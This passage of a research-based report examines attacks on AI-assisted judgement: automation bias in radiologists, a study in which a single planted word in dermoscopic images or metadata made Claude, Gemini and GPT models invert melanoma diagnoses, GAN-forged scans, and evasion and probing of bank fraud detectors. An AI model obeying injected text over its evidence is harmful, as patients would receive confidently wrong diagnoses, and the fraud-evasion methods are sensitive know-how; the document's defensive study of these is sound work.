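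| Readers | Followed wrong advice shown first | Revised towards wrong advice shown second |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 36.1% | 33.9% |
| Least experienced | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Most experienced | 30.0% | 28.3% |

The similarity between the two columns suggests that an independent look is not enough. Radiologists who had already read the image gave way almost as often as those who saw the advice first. They also gave way more often than people in the datasets Berger and colleagues analysed, who abandoned roughly 20% of their correct judgements. One explanation is that a shift of a single category seems like a reasonable difference of opinion. Radiologists might resist more if the AI called an obvious cancer normal. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends forming a reading before opening the AI output and documenting disagreements. On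 these figures, documenting disagreements may matter more, because someone else can then examine the conflict even if the radiologist changes the first reading.

The same six radiologists also read the mammograms with heatmaps, which highlight the regions that most influenced the model. Both error rates fell by about half, to 17.8% and 17.2%. This may overstate the benefit, since the heatmap session came last and the readers had already seen the same mammograms twice. The experimenters had altered the recommendation and not the image, so the heatmap presumably still reflected the model's actual findings, whereas in a real attack it would come from the misled model.

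Half of the 200 examinations showed cancer, a much higher share than in screening, and each experience group had only two radiologists. The percentages are therefore more reliable as evidence that wrong advice influences radiologists than as estimates of how often it would do so in a clinic.

Some experienced readers seem to resist false AI findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which wrongly marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely marked cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on 30 ratings, so the study could have missed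 a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

The effect can also be much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), an online experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first independently and then with AI. Wrong advice overturned correct initial estimates at a rate of 7%, and the AI improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common but seemed to make their consequences worse. More experienced participants depended less on the AI.

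In routine screening, clinicians may also dismiss a false alarm from the AI. The ScreenTrustCAD trial, which covered nearly 55,000 women in Sweden according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, used an AI tool as an independent third reader beside two radiologists. Clinicians called back only 4.6% of women flagged by the AI alone, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist alone, according to DOTmed. A fraudster who needed a false alarm to lead to treatment would rarely succeed there. Hiding a cancer from the AI would also achieve little as long as both radiologists still read every image independently.

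An attack that makes the AI miss a cancer is more dangerous when readers are influenced by the AI's failure to flag anything. If an attack produced misses like those of the commercial mammography tool that Taib and colleagues tested, their readers' median results suggest that readers would also miss about 61% of those cancers when using the AI and 29% when reading unaided. The 29% figure might be lower for an attack on an easy case, because the tool missed these cancers without being attacked and they may have been unusually subtle. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) adds that correct suggestions did not change how readers' eyes moved, and that the readers had little experience of working with AI. An accompanying editorial recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI system on local cases. This would catch a general decline in accuracy, but probably not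 an attack on one patient's scan.

### One misleading word in a skin image

An attacker may not need to calculate any perturbation. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested whether a single word could reverse a diagnosis. They took 52 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin) from a public archive. Half showed benign moles and half invasive melanomas, all confirmed by laboratory examination of the tissue. In April 2026 they submitted the images to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through the consumer websites.

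Each model saw every image three times in each of four versions. The first was unaltered. The second had the wrong label for that lesion, "malign" or "benign", in small letters in a corner. The third had the same word in the file's metadata, where a person looking at the picture would not see it. The fourth had the word in both places. Adding these labels is a form of prompt injection, an attack more familiar from text documents.

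| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Word in the image | Word in the metadata | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |

The models also stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged over the three altered versions, confidence rose by 0.5 points for Claude, 1.1 for Gemini and 6.3 for GPT-5.4. On unaltered images, the models contradicted themselves at least once in three attempts for 15% to 25% of the lesions. With the misleading word present, they did so for no more than 2%, so a user who repeated the question would almost always have received the same wrong answer.

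The attack barely changed most of the surrounding description. The prompt also asked for seven details, such as the patient's age, skin type and the lesion's location, and average accuracy on these went from 45.9% to 44.3%. Only lesion size showed a statistically reliable drop, from 60.5% to 53.2%. Some of the details, such as family history, cannot be determined from a photograph, yet the models answered anyway. The attack therefore added few signs of a general malfunction for a reader to notice.

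The models had little diagnostic skill to lose before their near-total collapse. Guessing would score 50% on this balanced set, and Gemini missed 22 of the 26 melanomas on the unaltered images. Because the planted word was always wrong, a model that copied it would score 0%, and the models came close to that. The experiment is strong evidence that these models gave the word priority over the picture, but it cannot show whether a specialised model with a firm and correct diagnosis would do the same.

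Güler and colleagues describe the design as a worst case because the attacker must know the true diagnosis to invert it. That requirement matters less for an attacker with a fixed aim. Someone who wants melanomas to pass as harmless could presumably write "benign" on every image without diagnosing any of them.

The study also had no clinician readers, so it provides no values for v or d. A dermatologist could still judge the lesion, which the attack did not alter, and might notice the word in the corner. Such a check is less likely on these consumer websites, because many users are patients or doctors from other specialties. Accidental text could have a similar effect. Güler and colleagues mention screenshots from teaching files that still carry the diagnosis, and hospital software that adds labels when it exports an image.

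### What an attacker needs, and defences for the model

To carry out a pixel-level attack, an attacker must alter the image file before it reaches the model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* lists compromised scanners, storage systems and networks as possible entry points. An outsider would have to break into one of these, but a clinic that submits its own images for reimbursement already controls the file. Knowing the target model helps, but developing the attack on a substitute model can be enough. The attack that used a misleading word required no knowledge of any model's internals.

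Finlayson and colleagues also tested a visible patch that works on any image. Even when they designed it on a substitute model, accuracy on all three tasks fell below 10%. An attacker could stick such a patch to a camera lens, compromising the image before any file existed. But a person looking at the image can often spot the patch.

Tampering with stored files is easier to detect. A scanner can compute a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, as soon as it takes the image. Any later change to a pixel, even one people can't see, produces a different code. Finlayson and colleagues suggest using hashes and having an independent organisation process the raw images so that neither doctors nor insurers can alter them. A hash doesn't protect against a patch on the lens or against whoever controls the scanner.

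Other defences process the image just before the model analyses it. Ghosh and colleagues tried adding random noise to the image, and compressing and then rebuilding it. With such defences, their attack's score fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on a medical model. This usefully reduces s, the chance that the manipulation fools the model, but much of the attack's effect remains. For planted words, Güler and colleagues propose, but did not test, removing metadata, detecting text in the image and verifying where the file came from.

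Developers can also train a model to withstand perturbations, but this often makes it less accurate on unaltered images. Suppose the more robust model were one percentage point less accurate and one case in 1,000 were attacked. Even if it stopped every attack, it would make about ten additional errors on unaltered images for each attack stopped. Finlayson and colleagues call this an ethical trade-off because the additional errors affect patients nobody had targeted.

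Hospitals may be slow to adopt these measures. In 2013, most still used a disease-coding scheme published in 1978, and major centres faced costs of up to $20 million each to replace it. Attackers could therefore exploit a known weakness in a diagnostic model for years after its developers had a fix.

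## Medical images in which the evidence itself is forged

Looking more carefully at a medical image may not help when an attacker has forged the anatomy in it. The attacker adds a tumour, removes one or synthesises the whole image, so the model and the clinician judge the same false evidence. With an invisible alteration, by contrast, the clinician still sees an accurate image. When the anatomy is forged, the catch rate (d) may be close to zero even if the look rate (v) is 100%.

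Forgery also makes the model less important to the attack. The formula s(1 − v·d) assumes that an attacker must fool the model first, but a forged scan can mislead a radiologist whatever the model reports. A model that isn't fooled could still help by disagreeing with the radiologist. If the forgery fools both, their agreement looks like independent confirmation, even though both relied on the same forged file.

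In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) describe several possible motives for forging medical scans. A patient could fake a spinal fracture to claim on a disability policy. An extortionist could alter a few scans in a hospital's archive and demand payment to reveal which ones. Someone could add a tumour to a political candidate's scan to make the candidate withdraw, and the fright might be enough even if doctors never operated.

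### How a generative model forges a finding

A generative model learns from many real images to produce new ones like them. Mirsky and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks against each other. One produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones, so each has to improve as the other does. Their system filled in a small region of a lung scan to match the surrounding tissue. A network trained on cancerous nodules (small lumps in the lung) produced a nodule there, and another trained on scans without cancer produced harmless-looking tissue.

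The forgery is convincing because it matches its surroundings. For comparison, the team used software to paste ready-made tumours into ten healthy scans. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had the wrong texture. A radiologist who knew to look for fakes identified all ten, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

### Lung cancers added to and removed from CT scans

Mirsky and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this attack on three-dimensional scans. In their main experiment, three radiologists with two, five and seven years' experience diagnosed 80 lung CT scans without knowing that any had been altered. The software had added cancer to 30 scans and removed it from another 30. The remaining 20 were genuine, half of them with cancer. The radiologists then learned of the attack and looked for fakes in 20 more scans, five of each kind. A screening model that had won a $1 million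 lung-cancer competition in 2017 also assessed the first 80 scans.

The table gives the share of forged cases in which each made the diagnosis the attacker wanted.

| Change to the scan | Radiologists, no warning | Radiologists, after warning | Screening model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99% | 60% | 100% |
| Cancer removed | 90% | 87% | 87% |

The first and last columns come from the study's patient-by-patient counts. The paper's introduction gives higher figures for removals, 94% for the unwarned radiologists and 100% for the model. Its results section also gives 70% and 90% for the warned condition, figures that result from counting the model as a fourth reader deceived by every forgery.

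The radiologists made only one mistake in 60 readings of the genuine scans, so lack of skill does not explain these errors. Only one of them reported anything unusual in the forgeries, some noise near where a nodule had been removed. The radiologists judged that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all needed follow-up. More experienced radiologists considered the fake cancers more dangerous.

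The warning helped mainly with added cancers, partly because one radiologist spotted a pattern that revealed several of them. It did little for removals, which radiologists can detect only by noticing that something is missing. The warned radiologists recognised only 2 of 30 removals and wrongly suspected a removal at 5 of 23 untouched sites. They also had little confidence in their answers, and Mirsky and colleagues expect that many radiologists in this position would not report a suspicion.

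The percentages after the warning are rough, because each comes from only 15 readings. Mirsky and colleagues argue that adding radiologists would probably not have changed the results, since the three agreed closely. But none had more than seven years' experience, so their agreement is weak evidence of how more senior readers would perform.

### Altered mammograms and the effect of training

Zhou and colleagues trained a diagnostic model on mammograms from 1,284 women, then used GANs to insert cancerous tissue into normal images and remove it from others. The altered images reversed the model's diagnosis in 251 (69.1%) of the 363 cases it had first classified correctly. Removing cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases and inserting it in 209 of 319. The gap may reflect the model's tendency to classify images as cancer-free, since it had missed 30 of 74 real cancers in the unaltered images.

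Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 images was real or fake. Since they made no diagnosis, the results don't show how often tampering would have changed a patient's care. The specialists next trained on 100 real images, each shown beside its altered version and a third image showing the difference, and then judged 440 new images.

| Reader's experience | Fakes identified, before → after training | Real images recognised, before → after training |
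|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Two readers found more fakes after training, but one of them, who had 13 years' experience, did so largely by calling more images fake. That reader recognised far fewer real images as real, and their overall accuracy went from 58% to 57%. The reader with 14 years' experience also got worse at recognising real images and didn't find more fakes. Only the reader with 12 years' experience clearly improved, from 67% to 75% overall. The two readers who spent the most time on the images were the least accurate.

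The training was basic, with no explanation of what to look for, and a better course might achieve more. Zhou and colleagues think some false alarms would be acceptable if more attacks were caught. That depends on how rare attacks are, because every false alarm means extra work on a genuine image.

### Synthetic X-rays from general-purpose models

The forgers in these two studies had to train a specialised model, but widely available AI systems can now produce an X-ray from a written request. In March 2026 the journal *Radiology* published a study by Tordjman and colleagues in which 17 radiologists first assessed and diagnosed 154 X-rays of various parts of the body. The radiologists did not know that ChatGPT (GPT-4o) had generated half of them. Seven of the 17 (41%) noticed unprompted that AI-generated images were present, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical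 Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

The 41% is a share of radiologists, not images, so it doesn't measure accuracy before the warning. Once the radiologists knew about the synthetic X-rays, they classified 75% of the images correctly. They classified 70% correctly in another set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, a generator built to produce chest X-rays. Random guessing would average 50% on either set.

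RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that individual radiologists' accuracy on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92%. Their experience ranged from 0 to 40 years and did not correlate with accuracy, although specialists in bones and joints did better than others. The synthetic images often looked too perfect, with smooth bones, very straight spines and unusually clean fractures. AI models were not a dependable safeguard either. GPT-4o correctly classified 85% of the images in the set that included its own forgeries, but Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified only 56%.

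A forger can avoid some of these flaws by starting from a real X-ray. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this with two newer models, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (July 2026). Both models produced X-rays showing one of four conditions, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung, from either a written description alone or a description and a real, normal X-ray.

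Four radiologists examined 1,280 synthetic X-rays and 320 genuine ones, one at a time. They knew they had to identify AI-generated images but not how many there were, so the study did not test detection without a warning. They recognised 45.0% of the synthetic images and accepted 92.4% of the genuine ones. The average of these two rates, 68.7%, is slightly below the accuracy Tordjman and colleagues measured after their warning. The radiologists recognised 56.1% of the synthetic images made from text alone, but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray.

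Each radiologist then looked again at the fakes of this second kind that they had missed. Each fake appeared beside a genuine X-ray, and the radiologist had to say which of the two was synthetic. The results below are for both models combined.

| Reader's experience | Recognised when shown alone | Missed fakes later picked out beside a genuine X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 43% | 98% |
| 16 years | 30% | 92% |
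| 13 years | 51% | 71% |
| 4 years | 12% | 69% |

The second test was easier, since the radiologists knew that exactly one image in each pair was fake and could guess correctly half the time. The improvement still suggests that many forgeries contain visible flaws that radiologists miss without a comparison. Wang and colleagues note that clinicians rarely have a matched genuine image to compare.

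The least experienced of the four readers did worst in both tests, but with so few readers, this could be due to individual differences rather than experience. Experience did not reliably help in the studies by Zhou and Tordjman and their colleagues. By contrast, in the mammography experiments on wrong advice, experienced readers followed the advice less often, perhaps because the images they were judging had not been forged.

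Relying on radiologists to spot fakes would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 X-rays were forged and radiologists performed as they did in Wang and colleagues' study. They would catch four or five of the forgeries and wrongly suspect about 760 genuine images, so fewer than 1% of the images they suspected would be forged. In practice, they would probably raise fewer false alarms but miss more forgeries, because people report targets less readily when they are rare, and 80% of the images in the study were synthetic.

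No published experiment appears to have tested the complete attack, in which a clinician diagnoses a forged image with advice from a model that the same forgery has caused to err. The existing studies therefore don't show how much the model's agreement would add to the clinician's confidence.

### Checks that use evidence outside the image

A reviewer can't rely on a forged image to reveal the forgery, so they need independent evidence. Zhou and colleagues point out that radiologists can often identify a wholly substituted image by comparing it with the patient's clinical notes, previous diagnoses and earlier scans. The ribs may have a different shape, or an old fracture may be missing. If the forgery changes only one region of the patient's own scan, the general anatomy still matches, and the reviewer has to look for an implausible change in the lesion.

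Earlier scans are most useful for detecting forgeries that remove a finding. If an earlier report describes a nodule that the new scan does not show, its absence needs an explanation. This check is impossible for a patient who has no earlier scans, and it may fail if the attacker can alter the hospital's archive. A written report stored in another system, or a copy of the scan at another hospital, would be more independent than an older file in the same archive.

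Symptoms and laboratory results may also contradict a forged image. Yet scans often carry more weight than other evidence, and Mirsky and colleagues note that some real lesions don't show up on other tests. A screening patient with early lung cancer may feel well, so a lack of symptoms doesn't prove that a nodule is fake. A forger may also be able to tamper with laboratory records.

Repeat imaging can show whether a scan was forged, provided the second scan doesn't pass through the same compromised system. Patients with an added cancer are more likely to be tested again, because a suspicious finding usually leads to further scans or a biopsy, which examines tissue and so doesn't depend on the image. But a patient whose cancer the attacker has removed gets an all-clear, and nobody orders a second scan. Radiologists who had been warned about the forgeries were also worse at detecting removed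 cancers than added ones.

Follow-up can't prevent every harm from a cancer added to a scan. The patient may live with a false diagnosis for weeks, and the candidate in the example by Mirsky and colleagues may already have withdrawn. So it also matters how soon the repeat scan happens.

Insurance and legal claims need a different check, because the claimant may supply the image. Wang and colleagues warn that people could make their own normal X-rays appear to show disease and use them to claim insurance or disability benefits. An insurer could request the original directly from the clinic or arrange a new examination. Asking another radiologist to study the submitted file would protect the insurer much less.

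### Signing images from scanner to screen

A digital signature can reveal tampering without anyone having to spot it by eye. The scanner computes a hash of the image, the short code described earlier, and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the scanner holds. The radiologist's viewing software recomputes the hash and uses a matching public key to check it against the signature. An attacker who alters the image could also replace an unsigned hash, but cannot produce a valid signature without the private key.

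This works equally well on invisible noise and on a forged tumour, however convincing it looks. It can also run on every image, so it doesn't depend on a reviewer becoming suspicious. Detectors that search for traces of forgery are less certain to work. Mirsky and colleagues found that one designed for ordinary photographs didn't work on their CT scans without adaptation, because the process that builds a CT image changes its noise.

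A signature can reveal only changes made after it is applied. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), part of the international standard for medical images, describes a signature that a technician or physician applies when approving an image. It verifies that the pixels are the ones the approver saw. If the image had already been forged, the approver would sign the forgery and the check would succeed. Tordjman and colleagues therefore recommend attaching a signature automatically at capture.

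Hospitals must also decide what to do with unsigned images. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, a 2020 review of security in hospital image archives, explains that where signed and unsigned images are both in use, an attacker can delete the signature. To prevent this, viewing software would have to reject unsigned images or mark them clearly, which is impractical while most scanners cannot sign images. A watermark, a signal hidden in the pixels, is harder to remove. But it degrades the image and has no common standard, and a diagnostic model might learn to respond to the watermark instead of the disease.

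Signatures have been part of the DICOM standard since 2001, but hospitals seem to use them rarely. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues knew of archive suppliers that offered the feature but had never seen it in use. According to the 2020 review, very few scanners could sign images. Hospitals had little reason to ask for the feature while their other equipment didn't support it, so manufacturers had little reason to add it. A small computer between a scanner and the archive could sign images on the scanner's behalf, but the viewing software would still have to verify the signatures.

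Managing the keys is another obstacle. Every device needs a certificate, and someone must renew it before it expires. The 2020 review found no widely accepted standard for doing this in an imaging network. Signatures also stop being trustworthy after a few years, but a patient's old scans may matter for decades. Hospitals would therefore need trusted timestamps to show that a signature was valid when the scanner made it. An expert interviewed in Healthcare Innovation's *Imaging Systems Vulnerable to Cyberattack* said that manufacturers left out many of the imaging standard's security features because they thought medical images were already safe.

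There appear to be no more recent counts of how many hospitals sign and verify their images. The standard itself still needs work, because its 2026 edition permits signatures based on old hash functions such as MD5 and SHA-1. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, proposes replacing these with modern methods while letting software still verify old signatures. The proposal was still a draft in March 2026, and hospitals would benefit only after manufacturers build the new methods into both scanners and viewing software.

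## Fraud, identity and content screening under repeated probing

Banks, lenders and online platforms handle far too many cases for a person to look at each one, as a radiologist does with scans. Instead, they use a model to score how suspicious each payment, application or post looks. Cases above a threshold go to a member of staff, or the system blocks them outright, and everything else passes automatically. An attacker can therefore avoid human review by keeping a case below the threshold.

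In such a case the look rate (v) is zero, so the formula s(1 − v·d) reduces to s, the chance that the manipulation fools the model. Better staff training would raise the catch rate (d) but would not change this result.

### What a review queue leaves out

Thresholds often depend on how many cases staff can review. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues assumed that a bank has enough staff to inspect about 1% of its monthly transactions, so they ranked the transactions by score and flagged only the top 1%. The invented queue below works the same way, with eight payments and enough staff to review three.

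| Score | Amount | What the payment is | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | €900 | Ordinary fraud | Reviewed and stopped |
| 0.91 | €2,000 | Genuine | Reviewed and released |
| 0.84 | €1,400 | Ordinary fraud | Reviewed and stopped |
| 0.62 | €3,100 | Genuine | Passes unseen |
| 0.41 | €6,000 | Disguised fraud | Passes unseen |
| 0.38 | €700 | Genuine | Passes unseen |
| 0.12 | €4,500 | Disguised fraud | Passes unseen |
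| 0.05 | €250 | Genuine | Passes unseen |

The reviewers stop both frauds that reach them and release the genuine payment, so their record is perfect. But half the frauds still go through, and these carry 82% of the money at stake. The bank might not learn of either one until a customer complained. If it doubled its staff and reviewed six payments, it would catch the €6,000 fraud but still miss the €4,500 one, and the reviewers would have to check two more genuine payments.

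A fraudster has an easier job than someone who alters a medical image. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) points out that investigators look at only a few suspicious transactions. A fraud that gets past the automatic checks therefore doesn't have to look natural to a person.

### How often disguised frauds evade a bank's model

In experiments from 2020, Carminati and colleagues measured how often disguised frauds stay out of the top 1%. They used about a million real transfers from one banking group, in two sets covering 2012–13 and 2014–15. The data contained no known fraud, so the team worked with banking experts to add synthetic cases modelled on common thefts by malware and phishing. They trained six detectors on payments from October to January, then used them to score payments from February, when the simulated attacks took place.

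The simulated attacker had a month of each victim's payment history but knew nothing about the bank's detector. As in the attacks on medical classifiers, the attacker used a substitute model, trained here on older bank data, and dropped any planned payment the substitute flagged. The ranges below cover three patterns of theft, with five to 20 payments per victim.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Disguised frauds missed | Victims for whom the bank detected the attack |
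|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | 3.8% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| Model that learns from analysts' feedback | 10.3% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Boosted decision trees | 6.4% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| System in use at the bank | 88.5% | 75–95% | 6–26% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98–100% | 0–5% |

The effect of the disguise is clearest in the random forest, because that model missed hardly any ordinary fraud. The bank's own system missed so much ordinary fraud that the disguise made little difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the bank's system, since the researchers used the bank analysts' existing settings and could not tune it like the others.

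The last column is more favorable to banks. An attacker who makes several payments from one account must keep all of them below the threshold, because a single alert can expose the series. Most payments got past the random forest, but the bank still noticed the attack on at least 68% of victims. Carminati and colleagues think this risk would deter a real criminal. However, their calculation counts every flagged fraud as caught, which amounts to setting d at 1. A reviewer who released the flagged payment would give the attacker another chance.

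Partial knowledge of the bank's system helped the attacker little. Against the neural network, for example, disguised frauds passed 85% to 93% of the time when the attacker knew how the bank summarised each customer's history, barely more often than when the attacker didn't. An attacker who knew everything, such as an insider with a copy of the model, was never detected. A better detector still limited the losses, because the attacker had to abandon more of the planned payments to evade it. In the pattern with the largest payments, this attacker stole about €23.2 million under logistic regression and €7.7 million under the random forest.

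These results come from one bank and from invented frauds. The attack is also hard to carry out, because it requires control of the victims' accounts, their payment histories and bank records to train on, which banks guard closely. *FRAUDability* (2023) estimates how susceptible individual customers are to fraud that the detector would miss, which could also help an attacker who has all this. The average rate may therefore understate the danger to some customers. A bank could use the same estimates to watch those customers' accounts more closely.

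### What repeated attempts reveal

An attacker without bank records can still learn from the system's answers. Suppose one of 1,024 possible rules decides which payments pass. Each acceptance or refusal can at best eliminate half of the remaining rules, so ten answers could in principle identify the right one. A system that also returned a score or a reason would reveal more with each answer.

A thief testing stolen cards learns much less than an attacker in this ideal case. The decision depends partly on the customer's history, which the thief usually can't see, so the same payment may pass on one card and fail on another. The bank also updates its model, and the thief may lose the card after a refused payment. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes earlier work on attackers who cannot reverse a decision, and a proposal by El-Awady to treat stolen-card use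 as a reinforcement learning problem, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards.

Lunghi and colleagues developed this idea into a full attack. They divide the features of a payment into those the attacker controls (c), such as the amount, those the attacker knows but cannot change (k), and those the attacker cannot see (u), such as past spending. The detector f returns 1 if it blocks the payment and 0 if it accepts it. Over T attempts, the attacker wants to maximise

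Σ [1 − f(cₜ, kₜ, uₜ)], summed over t = 1, …, T

which is simply the number of frauds that pass. There is no free practice, because every test is also a real attempt. The attacker has to balance trying new kinds of payment, which may reveal a better pattern, against repeating one that already works.

The table gives the average success rate in the settings where the attacker had least control. In the simulated data, the attacker could not see the customer's or the payment terminal's history. In the real data, from European cardholders in 2013, the attacker controlled a quarter of the features and could not see half of them.

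| Data and detector | Ordinary frauds missed | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | 18% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Simulated, neural network | 19% | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Real, random forest | 9% | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| Real, neural network | 10% | 88% | 94% | 96% |

The two detectors caught ordinary fraud about equally well, so a bank could not have told from their usual accuracy scores how differently they would hold up under repeated probing. In the simulated data, the attacker learned almost nothing about the random forest from 4,000 attempts, while the neural network was failing within the first 300. Carminati and colleagues also found random forests more robust, using different data and a different method of attack, which makes the finding more credible.

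Several features of the experiment favour the attacker. The detector stayed the same through all 4,000 attempts, and nobody investigated the refusals. Each refusal would normally block a card, so an attacker probing the random forest on the simulated data would have lost about 228 cards in the first 300 attempts. The detectors were also trained on data in which half the payments were fraudulent, whereas fraud usually makes up between 0.1% and 1% of banking data. The percentages may therefore not carry over to a working bank, but the contrast between the two detectors is large enough to take seriously.

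### Why corrections come late

A bank can correct its model only after it learns which payments were fraudulent. It learns this quickly for payments that staff review, but the model has already flagged those. For the rest, it mostly has to wait for customers to report fraud. Suppose customers take 30 days to report a fraudulent payment and the bank retrains its model once a month. A fraud pattern that gets past the model today could keep working for one to two months, which at ten payments a day means 300 to 600 fraudulent payments.

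Lunghi and colleagues accept that updates will eventually defeat a pattern of attack but warn that they may come too slowly to block it. Carminati and colleagues raise the possibility, which they did not test, that retraining might even make a detector more tolerant of fraud. Many detectors learn regularly from recent payments that they classified as legitimate, so an unreported fraud would enter this data as an example of normal behaviour.

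The delay is probably longer for loans. A lender finds out it misjudged an applicant when the repayments stop, perhaps a year later, and even then a borrower who lied can look much like one who lost a job. If the applicant never existed, there is also no real customer to complain about a false account.

### Forged identities and morphed photographs

Identity checks are meant to stop such applicants before they open an account. The system compares a live picture of the applicant with the photograph on an identity document and checks that the document is genuine. A fraudster can attack either check with a synthetic face, a forged document or a real document that belongs to someone who looks similar.

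Official figures give only a rough idea of how often this happens. The FBI counted AI-related scams for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025, recording 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI lists AI-generated identity documents among the methods, along with cloned voices and fake social media profiles. But investment scams made up $632 million of the losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, leaving $261 million for everything else. For comparison, IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, attributes $282 million in losses to card and check fraud of every kind.

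The FBI warns that the AI figures may be too low. They depend on victims realising that AI was involved and reporting it. The figures are evidence that AI-assisted fraud is common, but they don't measure how often screening fails because they leave out how many fraudsters passed an identity check.

A morphed photograph blends the faces of two people so that a face-recognition system may match it to either of them, as NIST explains. If one person obtains a passport with the blended picture, the other may be able to travel on it. *Fraudulent ID using face morphs* describes such documents as fraudulently obtained but genuine. An officer who examines the paper, the printing and the hidden patterns will find nothing wrong, because the passport office produced them all.

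The officer can still compare the photograph with the traveller, but the morph is designed to resemble the traveller. *Face morphing attacks* cites a study in which trained passport officers matched unfamiliar faces only about as well as university students did. As with a forged medical image, the attacker has altered the evidence that the reviewer would use to find the error. Guidance on morphs from NIST (2025) therefore covers both detection software and what an agency might do after a detector or a member of staff has flagged a photograph.

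### How a face-matching verdict shifts a person's judgement

When an identity check does reach a person, the algorithm's verdict is often already on the screen. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how much seeing a verdict affects people's judgments. They asked 376 volunteers to compare 12 difficult pairs of faces and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw no verdict, while the others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people". Of those who saw labels, some believed they came from a computer and others believed they came from another person.

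Without a label, volunteers accepted two different people as the same person 19% of the time. This rose to 25% when the pair was labelled "same" and fell to 17% when it was labelled "different". The label changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling two faces a match, without making them worse at telling faces apart, just as rare targets change how much evidence a searcher requires. Labels from a person had the same effect as labels from a computer, although more volunteers distrusted people than computers.

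An increase of six percentage points is small, but the labels' accuracy gave volunteers no reason to trust them. Each pair carried the right label for half the volunteers and the wrong one for the other half. The effect may depend on how hard the task is. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's decisions influenced people more when the faces were masked.

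*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes a more realistic test, in which people had a good algorithm to help them. The 129 participants judged 78 pairs of faces, each shown for two, five or ten seconds. They then saw the verdict of a system they knew to be 92.3% accurate and gave a final answer. The system's help raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, though the system alone would have done better.

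On the six pairs that the system got wrong, accuracy fell by about 31% of its starting level when faces were shown for ten seconds and by about 45% when they were shown for two or five. Participants switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one in 33% of cases where they had been guessing, but in only 6.7% of those where they had felt sure. The faces had disappeared by the time the system's verdict came up, so participants couldn't look again. A border officer with the traveller still at the desk might do better. However, the six pairs were those closest to the algorithm's threshold, and an impostor who borrows a lookalike's passport would tend to produce pairs like these.

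Impostors were far more common in both experiments than at a real border, where the share is much smaller than a tenth. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when these made up half the pairs, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. The paper's own experiments used 10% mismatches and an algorithm that made no errors on the faces tested. Participants who saw only the algorithm's yes-or-no verdict became more willing to declare a match than those who saw a similarity score, and no participant was as accurate as the algorithm.

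*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 study, finds that algorithms outperform most people even when those people have the algorithm's help. It therefore suggests that systems might send staff only the cases in which the algorithm is uncertain. This makes sense for ordinary errors, which cluster near the threshold. But it recreates the review queue, and a fraudster whose morph or synthetic face produced a confident match would pass without a human check.

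### Messages that people can read and classifiers miss

Content moderation has an advantage over fraud screening. A hateful post has to make sense to its audience, so a moderator who sees it will probably understand it too. The attacker tries to write a post that people will understand but the classifier will miss.

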